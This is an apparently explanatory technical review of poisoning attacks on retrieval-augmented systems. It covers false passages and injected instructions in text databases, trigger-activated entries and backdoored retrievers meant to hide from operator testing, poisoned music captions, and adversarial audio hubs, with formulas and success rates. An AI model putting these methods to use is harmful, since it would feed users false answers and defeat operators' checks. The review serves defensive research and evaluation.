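$$\cos(e_Q,e_P)=\frac{w+(1-w)\,c}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)\,c}}$$

With c = 0.60, the entry's rank falls as the harmful part grows:

| Words in the harmful part | Copied share w | Similarity (invented) | Rank among the five | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | yes |
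| 10 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1 | yes |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 2 | yes |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 3 | yes |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 4 | no |

An attacker would aim for entries like those between the first and last rows. The entry in the first row reaches the model but gives it no information, while the one in the last row has the most room to support a false answer but never reaches the model.

As the harmful part grows, the similarity falls towards c but not below it. The tension therefore depends on how closely the harmful part itself resembles the question. With c = 0.75, the 90-word version would score 0.79 and rank second, and it would stay in the top three however much text was added.

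### What PoisonedRAG measured

Zou and colleagues used three collections of questions, each with its own database. Natural Questions (NQ) has 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, has 5,233,329 Wikipedia passages, and MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 passages from the web. They took 100 questions with a single factual answer from each collection and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They added five poisoned entries per question and passed the top five entries to the model.

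The table compares the full method with partial versions, using PaLM 2 as the language model. In each cell, the first number is the share of the top five places that poisoned entries filled, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Content of the entries | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 / 0.03 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Harmful part only | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.57 |
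| Question and harmful part (black-box) | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Instruction that includes the question | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.71 |

On NQ and MS-MARCO the trade-off appears as expected, and joining the parts largely removes it. On HotpotQA the harmful part was retrieved well on its own, probably because HotpotQA questions name several connected people or things, and a passage that answers such a question has to repeat those names. This corresponds to a high c in the example above. On NQ, passages containing only the harmful part filled fewer than half of the places, yet the attack succeeded on 69% of questions, so it did not always need a majority of the places.

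The effect of a poisoned entry also depends on the type of retriever. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) planted copied questions, with and without added text, in two databases of a few thousand documents each. It measured nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the ranking. For BM25, which matches keywords, the copied question caused nearly all the damage and the added text made almost no difference. For LSA, which compares meanings, added text reduced the damage by 0.045 on NFCorpus, a medical database, and by almost nothing on the other, a collection of scientific claims. On the scientific claims, five planted documents, about 0.1% of the database, lowered the nDCG of a retriever that combines both methods from 0.465 to 0.183. Such entries can therefore make answers worse just by pushing out good evidence,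 even if the model uses none of their content.

Zou and colleagues tested eight language models, all from 2023 or earlier: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. The black-box attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across the 24 combinations of model and collection. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

Access to the retriever's parameters did little to help the attack. On NQ with PaLM 2, the white-box and black-box versions both succeeded 97% of the time. On MS-MARCO with the larger LLaMA-2, the white-box version succeeded less often, 74% of the time compared with 91%. Zou and colleagues suspect that swapping tokens damages the meaning of the text, and that an intact question helps the model connect the false answer to what the user asked. If so, keeping the choice of retriever secret offers little protection against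 an attacker who can guess the question.

More elaborate systems were somewhat harder to mislead. Two designs that check retrieved text for relevance or usefulness reduced the success rate of black-box attacks on NQ to 77% and 78%. Relevance is a weak test because the attacker writes the entries to be relevant. Against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, the success rate was 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

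*Prevented is Not Protected* reran the attack and found that five planted passages changed 90 of 100 NQ answers to the attacker's. When the experimenters removed the passages and asked again, 87 of the 90 changed back, which is good evidence that the planted text caused the errors.

### One entry instead of five

Planting five entries per question gives the attacker a generous allowance when the system retrieves five passages, since the planted entries can fill every slot. *Prevented is Not Protected* tested how many the attack needs by keeping one planted passage at a time and removing the others. In most cases, that one passage was enough to reproduce the false answer.

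*One Shot Dominance* (2025) aims to make a single poisoned entry change the output reliably. It identifies two obstacles on the generation side. Language models tend to give an answer that several retrieved documents share, and one that agrees with what they learned in training. The paper's method, AuthChain, extracts the people, things and relations in the question and has a language model write a passage covering all of them, so that the text resembles the question in content without copying it. It then adds signs of authority, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date, to counter what the target model learned in training.

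With one entry per question, AuthChain's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on NQ. The six models tested included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, so the weakness is not limited to models from 2023. AuthChain beat a single PoisonedRAG entry by 21.7% to 36.7%, although its entries reached the top five retrieved results slightly less often. Most of the gain must therefore have come after retrieval, because the models were more likely to follow AuthChain's entries.

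*ToxicRAG* counters the model's prior knowledge in a different way, using an entry that states that the familiar answer used to be right, describes invented events that changed it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. The language model cannot easily rule this out, because facts do change after training ends. The attack's success rate ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 on NQ, 0.74 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.61 to 0.63 on MS-MARCO across four models of at most eight billion parameters.

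These figures come from very small databases. The main NQ experiments used 115 to 127 clean passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full collection. The attacker added one entry for each of 100 questions, so poisoned entries made up nearly half of the database, although most of them concerned questions other than the one being asked. The results show that a single narrative can change a model's output once it is in the context. They are much weaker evidence about whether such an entry would reach the top-k of a large database.

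In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) found that retrieving poisoned text was usually not enough to change the answer. The thesis tested PoisonedRAG-style passages on a system that answers questions about UK building rules using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model. With one poisoned passage per question, the system retrieved the poison every time. The attack succeeded more often as the number of passages rose from one to three to five, but even with five it succeeded on only 33 of 150 questions (22%).

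Several differences from PoisonedRAG could explain the gap. The system passed 20 passages to the model, so five poisoned ones made up at most a quarter of them, and Zou and colleagues had found that success falls once the number of retrieved passages exceeds the number of poisoned entries. The system also drew on an automatically built graph of facts. The thesis defined success more strictly, requiring the answer to contain the attacker's value and omit the correct one. The newer model may also have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

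### Instructions as the harmful part

Once retrieved, a poisoned entry must lead the model to produce the output the attacker wants. A false passage does this by giving the model evidence for the wrong answer, while an indirect prompt injection does it without evidence, by telling the model what to output.

The last row of the table above shows how an instruction compared with false passages in *PoisonedRAG*. The instruction contained the target question, which helped retrieval, but it still filled fewer of the top places on NQ and MS-MARCO than the false passages did, so part of its lower success there was due to retrieval. HotpotQA gives a fairer comparison because both kinds of entry filled nearly every place. The instruction succeeded 93% of the time on that dataset, and the false passages 99%. Zou and colleagues also note that instructions are easier to detect than false statements.

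On the models in *One Shot Dominance*'s single-entry tests, a plausible passage worked better than a direct order. HijackRAG, the instruction-based attack, combines the copied question with text meant to divert the model's attention and an order to print the false answer. AuthChain, which uses a plausible passage, beat it by 31.0% to 46.5%, a wider margin than over PoisonedRAG. HijackRAG's entries also reached the top five less often than AuthChain's, but the difference was only 5.0%, too small to explain most of AuthChain's lead.

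Instructions give an attacker more flexibility than a false passage, which supports only one answer to one question. With an instruction, the attacker can demand the same behaviour whatever the user asked, including an action if the model has access to tools. *Eyes-on-Me* exploits this flexibility by building a document from two parts that can be replaced separately, one to attract the retriever and one containing the instructions for the model. Earlier attacks required a new document for every topic, but this design lets an attacker keep the instructions and replace only the part that secures retrieval.

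Instructions lose this advantage if no part of the system follows them. In the ImageAuditor experiments, text-to-image models largely ignored the instruction, so an attacker targeting such models would have to rely on descriptions, or on a language model that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the generator.

### Entries that wait for a trigger

An attacker may want an entry to act only on certain requests and stay out of sight otherwise. This turns the retrieval condition into a pair of requirements. Let t be the trigger, q an ordinary request, and $s_k(\cdot)$ the score of the k-th best clean entry. Then P must satisfy

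$$\mathrm{sim}(q\oplus t,\,P)>s_k(q\oplus t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{sim}(q,\,P)<s_k(q)$$

for as many requests q as possible. The first inequality places the entry in the top-k whenever the trigger appears, and the second keeps it out at other times. An operator who tests the system with ordinary requests will then see nothing unusual. ImageSentinel's random letters are a trigger of this kind.

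Phantom, a 2024 attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, applies this idea to text systems. The attacker no longer needs to know the question, only a word or phrase that it will contain. The harmful part of the entry must therefore work with questions the attacker has never seen, so it is better suited to causing a fixed behaviour, such as refusing to answer, than to promoting one false fact. *One Shot Dominance* classes Phantom as a white-box method, which limits who can use it.

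### How much the attacker must know about the request

Most of these results, except those for triggered attacks, assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. PoisonedRAG copies the question word for word into the poisoned entry. Zou and colleagues tested this assumption when they considered rewording as a defence. They had GPT-4 paraphrase each question five times, then searched with the paraphrases and left the poisoned entries unchanged.

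| Collection | Success with the original question | Success with paraphrases | Poisoned share of the top five, original and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96, 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89, 0.70 |

The attacker needs to know what users will ask, but the exact wording matters much less. This is fairly easy for common factual questions.

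When Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 NQ questions that the attacker had not targeted, black-box poisoned entries appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. This helps an attacker avoid notice, but it also means that a poisoned passage has a narrow reach. But the questions were chosen at random, so few can have been close to a targeted one. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) uses a more demanding design, which separates the questions used to write the poisoned entries from 5,000 unseen questions on each topic.

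The attacker needs much less foresight when a database is small and covers a single subject, because almost any request lies close to almost any entry. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) studied a database of policy rules in which one planted rule made up 1.6% of the entries, which implies about 60 genuine rules. About 85% of the test prompts retrieved it. With about five planted rules (7.7% of entries), the model received an average of 2.65 of them per prompt. Adding more had little effect because planted rules already filled most of the places available for retrieved rules.

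### Does a larger database dilute the poison?

The thesis on building rules cites J. Lin's 2026 graduation project at Jinan University, which reproduced PoisonedRAG and found that the attack succeeded less often as the database grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. At first sight, this seems to conflict with *PoisonedRAG*, where the smallest database had 2.7 million passages. Zou and colleagues also built a chatbot on 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, and their black-box attacks still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

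The retrieval condition suggests how both findings could hold. An entry's similarity to the request does not depend on the size of the database. Adding clean entries lowers its rank only if they score higher, and a million passages on unrelated subjects may include none that do. A database of a few dozen documents may contain hardly anything that answers a given question, so the first relevant additions can lower a poisoned entry's rank substantially. Lin's finding of dilution may reflect this early stage, or Lin's poisoned entries may have matched their questions less closely than Zou and colleagues' did.

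Success rates across databases of different sizes give the same impression. The figures below are for poisoned false passages. Ranges cover the language models tested, except in the last row, where they cover three sets of questions.

| Database | Clean entries | Poisoned entries per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, sampled | 115–127 | 1 | 0.86–0.91 |
| HotpotQA, sampled | 200 | 1 | 0.74–0.80 |
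| UK building rules | 850 | 5 | 0.22 |
| MS-MARCO, sampled | 9,139 | 1 | 0.61–0.63 |
| NQ, full | 2,681,468 | 5 | 0.88–0.97 |
| HotpotQA, full | 5,233,329 | 5 | 0.93–0.99 |
| MS-MARCO, full | 8,841,823 | 5 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Wikipedia | 21,015,324 | 5 | 0.94–1.00 |

These rows differ in attack, model and scoring, so they don't isolate the effect of database size. They do show that size alone doesn't make a database safe. The lowest rate comes from one of the smaller databases, where the model received many more passages at once.

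*SilentRetrieval* (2026) compared database sizes within one study. As the database grew 210-fold, from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions for which a poisoned entry reached the top ten fell only from 86.4% to 74.2%. The attack success rate fell more, by 18.3 percentage points. This larger drop suggests that a bigger database also supplies better clean passages, which compete with the poison inside the prompt. The 100,000-passage version used a separately reduced collection, so some of the change may come from how the databases were built.

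Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that attacks became much less effective on expanded versions of the standard test collections. If this is because good passages compete with poisoned ones, an operator gains more from adding several good passages on the most important questions than from simply enlarging the database.

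Many large services save time by using an approximate index such as HNSW, which links neighbouring embeddings and compares the request with only some of the entries. The search can therefore miss a poisoned entry even if its score is high enough for retrieval. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* therefore questions whether exact search, which checks every entry, is still the right way to test attacks on large databases, and compares the two methods on up to a million documents.

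### What counts as success

In most of these studies, researchers choose a wrong answer in advance and search for it in the output. This makes scoring quick, but it can overcount or undercount successes. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains the target phrase, so a model that mentions the false claim in order to reject it would count as a success. When they checked the answers by hand, the black-box success rate on NQ fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2, so the error was small for short factual answers.

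The building-rules study shows the opposite error. In one test, He planted invented notices announcing that a rule had changed. The system repeated the false notice in all 18 answers, yet automatic scoring often marked them correct because they still contained the right value, even though a reader would have been misled into thinking that value was out of date. The wording of answers also gave little warning of poisoning. Across the main experiment, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points but reduced the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points.

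Scoring an attack is even harder when the output is not text. A poisoned music caption has no preset wrong answer that a program could search for in the recording, so researchers have to decide which changes in the sound count as success and how large they must be.

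## What happens when music captions are poisoned?

*Mental Damage* (Wen et al., May 2026) appears to be the only published test of caption poisoning in a music generator. A few planted captions made up most of the top-k results, and the generated music moved much closer, by an automatic measure, to a style the attacker had chosen to defeat the user's purpose. The study included no listeners, so it is unclear what a person would have noticed.

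The attacker in this scenario is an outside contributor who adds captioned recordings to public sources that the operator later collects. The attacker cannot see inside the database, the retriever or the generator.

### An anchor and a payload

A poisoned caption has to satisfy the same retrieval and generation conditions as a poisoned text passage. Wen and colleagues give each condition its own part of the caption:

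$$c_p = c_{\text{anchor}}(q)\,\Vert\,c_{\text{payload}}(t)$$

Here q is the user's request, t is the style the attacker wants (the target category), and the double bar joins the two texts. The anchor repeats the user's purpose, for example by calling the recording background music for studying, so that the caption ranks high. The payload describes the target style's instruments, timbre, reverberation and pace.

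The payload describes how the target style sounds without naming it. For a spooky target, it would mention hollow reverberation or out-of-tune sustained notes. Wen and colleagues expect such descriptors to steer a music generator more reliably than a label and to fit better with a calm anchor. The descriptors would also evade a filter that searches captions for alarming words.

They describe the attacker's problem as a trade-off between the two parts:

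$$\max_{c_p}\; R(c_p;q)+\lambda\,S(c_p;t)$$

R measures how plausibly the retriever would return the caption for the request, and S measures how strongly the caption steers the music towards the target. The weight λ sets how much S counts relative to R. As λ increases, the best caption changes from a near copy of the request to one that is mostly payload.

The sum R + λS doesn't fit this problem well, because a caption outside the top-k has no effect however strong its payload. Suppose caption A has R = 0.9 and S = 0.5, and caption B has R = 0.4 and S = 0.9 (these scores are invented). With λ = 1, A's total is higher, at 1.4 against 1.3. With λ = 2, B's total is higher, at 2.2 against 1.9, even if the retriever never returns captions with an R below 0.6. Maximizing S among the captions that reach the top-k would be more accurate. This made no difference to the experiment, because Wen and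 colleagues report no values for R, S or λ. Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the captions from instructions in plain English.

### An opposite that sounds similar

An attacker who wants to spoil calm study music might think of rock first. But rock is usually louder, faster and denser than study music, so its description would clash with the anchor. Wen and colleagues expect such a caption to rank lower and to make the generated music less stable. Horror ambience would also defeat the user's purpose, yet it shares a slow tempo, a sparse texture and sustained sounds with calm music. They express the choice as

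$$t^*=\arg\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathrm{Oppose}_{\text{func}}(s,t)-\mathrm{Conflict}_{\text{desc}}(s,t)\big)$$

where s is the category of music the user wants and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of possible targets. The first term measures how far a target works against the user's purpose, and the second how much its sound differs from what the user expects. Invented scores for a request for calm study music show how the rule works:

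| Possible target | Opposition in purpose | Conflict in sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Lullabies | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Horror ambience | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues multiplied the conflict term by a weight β. Setting β to zero would ignore the sound, and a large β would favour targets that sound almost the same as the requested music. The later version drops β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Neither version reports scores, and Sonnet 4.6 also picked the targets.

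Wen and colleagues' published example starts from a request for something slow and simple to quiet the mind before sleep. The target is ritualistic dark drone ambient, which, like sleep music, has continuous drones, a very slow tempo, low frequencies and little change of pitch. Four of the five planted captions have an anchor that echoes the request, followed by details such as detuned layers. The fifth contains only acoustic descriptors, possibly because the language model was instructed to use only those and to avoid words for mood or purpose. Wen and colleagues did not test captions with and without anchors, so it is uncertain how much the anchors contributed to retrieval.

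The example also shows how hard it is to establish that two kinds of music have opposite functions. Dark drone music might unsettle one person and send another to sleep. A language model classified it as opposing rest, and nobody checked that classification with listeners.

### How many of the retrieved captions were poisoned

Wen and colleagues used the 5,521 captions of MusicCaps as the database, CLAP as the retriever and the smallest version of MusicGen as the generator. They sampled 50 categories of music that users might want, such as music for sleep. Each category had one request, one target and five poisoned captions. The five captions for each request made up about 0.09% of the database, and all 250 together would make up 4.3%.

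The retriever returned k captions per request, with k set to three, five or ten. The two reported rates are precision, the poisoned share of the retrieved captions, and recall, the share of the five planted captions that the retriever found. Multiplying precision by k gives the average number of poisoned captions per request.

| k | Precision | Recall | Poisoned captions among those retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
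| 3 | 0.980 | 0.588 | 2.9 of 3 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 4.5 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.472 | 0.944 | 4.7 of 10 |

The two lowest figures in the table look like failures of the attack but are close to the highest possible values. When the retriever returns three captions, it can find at most three of the five planted ones, so recall cannot exceed 3/5 = 0.6. When it returns ten, at least five must be clean, so precision cannot exceed 5/10 = 0.5. In general, with five planted captions,

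$$\text{recall}\le\frac{\min(k,5)}{5},\qquad \text{precision}\le\frac{\min(k,5)}{k}$$

The same limits cap the F1 score, which combines the two rates. F1 was 0.735, 0.908 and 0.629 for the three values of k, compared with highest possible scores of 0.75, 1 and 0.667. The peak at five captions therefore mainly reflects the number that Wen and colleagues planted, rather than a more effective attack.

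Across all 50 requests, these rates mean that 147 of 150 retrieved captions were poisoned at k = 3, 227 of 250 at k = 5, and 236 of 500 at k = 10. Raising k from 5 to 10 added 241 clean captions and only nine poisoned ones. Retrieving more captions therefore dilutes this attack, unless the attacker also plants more.

The precision at k = 5 is similar to what Zou and colleagues measured for poisoned text passages. Music databases may make retrieval easier for the attacker than text databases do. MusicCaps captions mostly describe what a recording sounds like, so few of them probably match a request as closely as a caption that repeats the request's purpose.

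The test began with the poisoned captions already in the database, so it did not include the collection step.

### How far the music moved

Wen and colleagues compared the generated music with the user's request and with the target category, using the average CLAP similarity in each case.

| k | Similarity to the request, clean database | Similarity to the request, poisoned database | Similarity to the target, clean database | Similarity to the target, poisoned database |
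|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Similarity to the target rose by 0.20 at every k. Wen and colleagues say it "nearly doubled", which fits k = 10 (1.95 times) better than k = 3 (1.7 times). The ratio is higher at k = 10 only because the starting similarity is lower. As a rough comparison, 0.20 is more than four times the gap between sensible and random additions in Wu and colleagues' experiments, although the two studies may have used different versions of CLAP.

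The result for k = 10 is the most worrying for an operator. On average, 5.3 of the ten captions were clean, yet the music moved as far towards the target as when nearly every caption was poisoned. This may be because the poisoned captions all describe one kind of sound, while the clean ones come from different recordings and have less in common. If so, a clean majority would not protect a music generator as long as the poisoned captions describe similar sounds. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

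The music's similarity to the request fell by 0.05 at k = 3 and by 0.04 at k = 5, and rose by 0.01 at k = 10. The paper calls this largely unchanged and concludes that an operator could not detect the attack by checking whether the music fits the request. That is fair for k = 10. At k = 3 the score fell by 15%, and whether a check could detect that depends on how much the score varies between ordinary requests, which the paper does not report.

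Part of this stability may also come from the test's design. CLAP was used both to rank the captions by closeness to the request and to score whether the music fitted the request. If CLAP wrongly rates a caption as a good match, it may rate music made from that caption as a good match too.

### Would a listener notice?

CLAP similarity correlates weakly with human judgement of individual recordings. In *Human-CLAP*, Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) had listeners rate how well 2,405 recordings of everyday sounds matched their descriptions. The rank correlation between these ratings and CLAP similarity was 0.280 for one widely used version of CLAP and 0.278 for another. Wu and colleagues found similarly low values for music. Only about four people rated each recording in *Human-CLAP*, so noise in the ratings lowers these correlations somewhat. Noise cannot be the only cause, because a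 version of CLAP that Takano and colleagues retrained on human ratings reached 0.457 on the same recordings.

CLAP does better when it compares averages. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, asked more than 2,500 people to compare clips from 12 music generators. Versions of CLAP trained on music ranked the generators by fit to the prompt in much the same order as the listeners did. Wen and colleagues also report averages, so the rise of 0.20 probably reflects a real change in the sound. But Grötschla and colleagues used prompts of three tags for genre, instrument or mood. A sentence about winding down before sleep is harder to match with a recording, so the scores for similarity to the request deserve less trust than those for the target.

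The attack also depends on distinctions that CLAP may be bad at making. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) wrote two captions for each of 400 short music recordings, using the same words in both. One was correct, and the other swapped a property between two instruments, so that a distorted guitar with a clean piano became a clean guitar with a distorted piano. They then checked which caption each model placed closer to the recording. Four models that embed music and text together, including two versions of CLAP, chose correctly between 43.1% and 51.9% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50%.

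The problem already appears in the text embeddings. Swapping the property changed a caption's meaning but moved its embedding by a median distance of only 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model. Replacing words with synonyms kept the meaning but moved the embedding farther, by 0.062 to 0.122. Cheng and Lerch conclude that the models treat a caption almost as an unordered collection of words.

This limits what the measured shift can establish but doesn't invalidate it, since poisoned and clean captions use different words. Wen and colleagues chose targets that share most of their sound with the requested music, so the two differ only in details and the feeling those details produce. A higher CLAP score could mean that the music became menacing, or only that it had more low drones. Their definition of the score also doesn't specify whether they compared the music with the target category's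 name or with a longer description. If they used the planted captions as that description, the higher score would partly show that MusicGen follows its prompt.

An audio language model would not easily replace human listeners. In Cheng and Lerch's test, Qwen2-Audio chose the right caption 68.1% of the time, but it reached 64.4% without hearing the recordings, by picking the more plausible text. It scored 53.7% on a set of recordings designed to remove this advantage.

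A listening test could settle most of this. People would hear music generated with clean and poisoned databases, without knowing which was which, and say whether each piece suited studying or sleep and how it made them feel. *Mental Damage* suggests psychological harm in its title and mentions therapy as a possible use, but without such a test it provides no evidence that the music would harm anyone, or even that users would find it unsuitable. Listeners might also immediately notice something that a CLAP check misses, which would make the attack less stealthy than the paper suggests.

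### What one experiment leaves undecided

The same language model wrote the requests, chose the targets and wrote the poisoned captions. In the sleep example, the captions reuse the request's words. A real attacker would have to guess how people phrase such a request, and the study does not measure how much less often the captions would be retrieved if the guess were wrong. For text systems, paraphrasing the question caused only a moderate loss. Repeating the music test with requests collected from real users after the captions were written would measure the loss for music systems.

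Wen and colleagues claim that acoustic descriptors steer the music better than the name of the target style. They say their two-part design makes this comparison easy, but they don't report one. Attackers would have a simpler method if style names work just as well. If style names fail, a filter for suspicious ones would stop only attacks that were already weak.

Another useful control would be five harmless captions written by the same language model, describing an ordinary style. The clean database contains varied human descriptions, whereas the planted captions are similar to one another and read like prompts for a generator. Some of the measured effect may come from this difference in form. The harmless captions would show how much the music changes when the added text isn't meant to defeat the user's purpose.

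The study also doesn't report whether the system joined the captions to the request or had a language model rewrite them. The language model might drop details that clash with the user's purpose, or it might turn five similar captions into one clear and forceful description. In a system like the one Ding and colleagues tested, where a person chooses among the retrieved terms, someone making sleep music might leave out "detuned", but nobody has tested this.

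The results are averages over 50 categories with no measure of spread, so they don't show how consistent the effect is. A mean rise of 0.20 could come from a moderate rise in every category, or from a rise of 0.40 in half of them and none in the rest. The study also doesn't define a threshold for success on a single request, so it has no attack success rate to compare with those for text systems.

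All of the music came from one small model. In Grötschla and colleagues' comparison of 2024 versions, the commercial service Suno scored well above every size of MusicGen on both prompt fit and listener preference. A generator that follows its prompt more closely might also follow poisoned captions more closely, or it might give more weight to the user's stated purpose. The effect on commercial services could therefore be larger or smaller.

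Wen and colleagues recommend stricter checks on what enters the database and on what the retriever returns, but they tested no defence. Even a basic search for near-duplicates might catch five captions that resemble each other and all fit one request. As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Altering the recording instead of the caption

Many audio search systems compare the request with the recordings themselves, and a false caption would not affect their ranking. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, attack this design by changing the sound. They start with any recording g and look for a small change δ to its waveform:

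$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(f_A(g+\delta),\,\bar e\big)$$

The function $f_A$ is the audio encoder, and $\bar e$ is the average of the embeddings of about 100 sample requests. The limit ε caps the change at any point of the waveform, so that the recording keeps its original content. The search moves the recording's embedding towards the centre of the requests, where it lies fairly close to all of them. The recording becomes a "hub", an item that ranks high for many unrelated requests. In one illustration, a recording of a barking dog becomes a top match for jazz and classical music.

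The test used 816 clips from AudioCaps, altering one at a time. The altered clip ranked first for 52.2% of text requests with the embedding model ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP, and it reached the top ten for 81.3% and 85.8%. Before the attack, the two models ranked the correct clip first for only 10.6% and 6.2% of requests. This weakness probably made it easier for the altered clip to outrank the correct one.

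One altered recording thus reached many different requests, while each set of five poisoned captions in *Mental Damage* targeted a single request. But the attacker needed the embedding model's parameters, which the caption attack does not require. The recording attack was also tested on a database less than a sixth the size of MusicCaps.

The audio test covered only retrieval. Some sound generators condition on retrieved recordings, so a hub retrieved for one of them could influence many outputs. It might also have little effect, because the waveform is changed to move its embedding in one encoder, and the generator may use a different one. Nobody appears to have tested this with sound.

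## What happens when the retrieved images are the condition?

The experiment with altered recordings tested only retrieval, so it did not show whether a planted item would change the finished output. Researchers have tested both steps with images by attacking retrieval-augmented diffusion models, which condition each new image on the stored images closest to the request. Two attacks, both presented at conferences in 2026, make such a model draw a subject of the attacker's choice whenever a request contains a trigger.

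In BadRDM, by Fang and colleagues, the attacker supplies a retriever containing a backdoor, a hidden association that only the trigger activates. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* presents the other attack, JOB ("jointly optimized backdoor"), in which the attacker has to accept the operator's existing retriever and searches for a trigger that works with it.

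| | BadRDM attacker | JOB attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Supplies all of it | Adds four images per target |
| Retriever | Supplies a fine-tuned version | Cannot change it |
| Diffusion model | Needs no access | Sends requests and sees the pictures |
| Trigger | Chooses it freely | Has to find one that works |

Both teams tested the 2022 design by Blattmann and colleagues and set k to four.

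### Training a retriever to respond to a trigger

Fang and colleagues assume, as *TrojanRAG* did for text, that the attacker publishes a database together with its retriever. The attacker starts from CLIP and fine-tunes it on 500,000 pairs of web images and captions. Adding the trigger to a caption $t_i$ gives a second version, $t_i'$, and the poisoning loss applies to these triggered captions:

$$L_{\text{poi}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{S(e_{\text{tar}},e_{t_i'})}{S(e_{\text{tar}},e_{t_i'})+\sum_{j=1}^{N}S(e_{v_j},e_{t_i'})}$$

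Here $e_{\text{tar}}$ is the average embedding of the images the attacker wants the system to retrieve. The $e_{v_j}$ are the embeddings of other images, including the one the caption describes. S is the same function as in CLIP's loss. The fraction is the target's share of the triggered caption's total similarity, and training raises it.

Suppose that the temperature τ in S is 0.1, as in the experiments, and that there is only one other image. If a triggered caption starts with a similarity of 0.10 to the target and 0.30 to the other image, the fraction is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{3})=0.12$ and the loss is 2.13. If training changes the similarities to 0.65 and 0.10, the fraction rises to 0.996 and the loss falls to 0.004. These similarities are invented, but Fang and colleagues measured an increase of 0.55 in the similarity between triggered requests and the target images.

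As in *Backdoor in the Loop*, a second loss keeps ordinary searches working. This utility loss, $L_{\text{benign}}$, is CLIP's original training loss applied to captions without the trigger, and training looks for the retriever parameters w that minimize the weighted sum:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{benign}}+\lambda L_{\text{poi}}\big]$$

The weight λ started at 0.1 and fell to 0.05 halfway through. Removing the utility loss barely changed the attack's success rate (96.7% without it, 96.4% with it) but made the images for ordinary requests worse, so the utility loss serves to hide the attack. CLIP-FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), rose from 3.7 to 6.8.

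Fang and colleagues changed CLIP's text encoder and froze its image encoder. The stored images therefore keep their original embeddings, and the trigger changes only the request's embedding. Freezing the image encoder also made training more stable, but training still collapsed once or twice during the project, which typically means starting it again from the beginning.

### Choosing the target images

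The attacker influences the picture only through retrieved images, so those images have to represent the target clearly. Fang and colleagues choose them in two ways, depending on the task.

In class-conditional generation, a request is a fixed sentence containing the name of a class, such as "pelican". The database is the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker runs an image classifier over the pictures of the target class and keeps the four with the lowest entropy:

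$$v_{\text{tar}}=\arg\min_{v\subseteq v_s}\sum_{x\in v}H\big(f_{\text{aux}}(x)\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

The set $v_s$ contains the database's images of the target class, and $f_{\text{aux}}$ gives the classifier's probability $p_c$ for each class c. The entropy H is low when the classifier is confident. An image rated 98% pelican and 2% stork has an entropy of 0.10, and one split evenly between the two has 0.69. The four images come from the database, so this version of the attack needs no outside images.

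In text-to-image generation, the target is a sentence, such as a description of a tiger in a forest. The attacker uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available image generator, to generate many images from the sentence and keeps the four whose embeddings are closest to the sentence's. The attacker then adds these four images to a database of 20 million.

Selecting images for classes and generating them for sentences both improved the attack. For classes, the success rate was 75.6% when the attack aimed at the average of all the class's images, 84.8% with a random batch, and 90.9% with the four selected images. For sentences, it was 82.8% with the one existing image that matched the target, 89.6% with one generated image, and 96.4% with four. About half of the improvement for sentences therefore came from using a generated image, and the rest came from using more of them.

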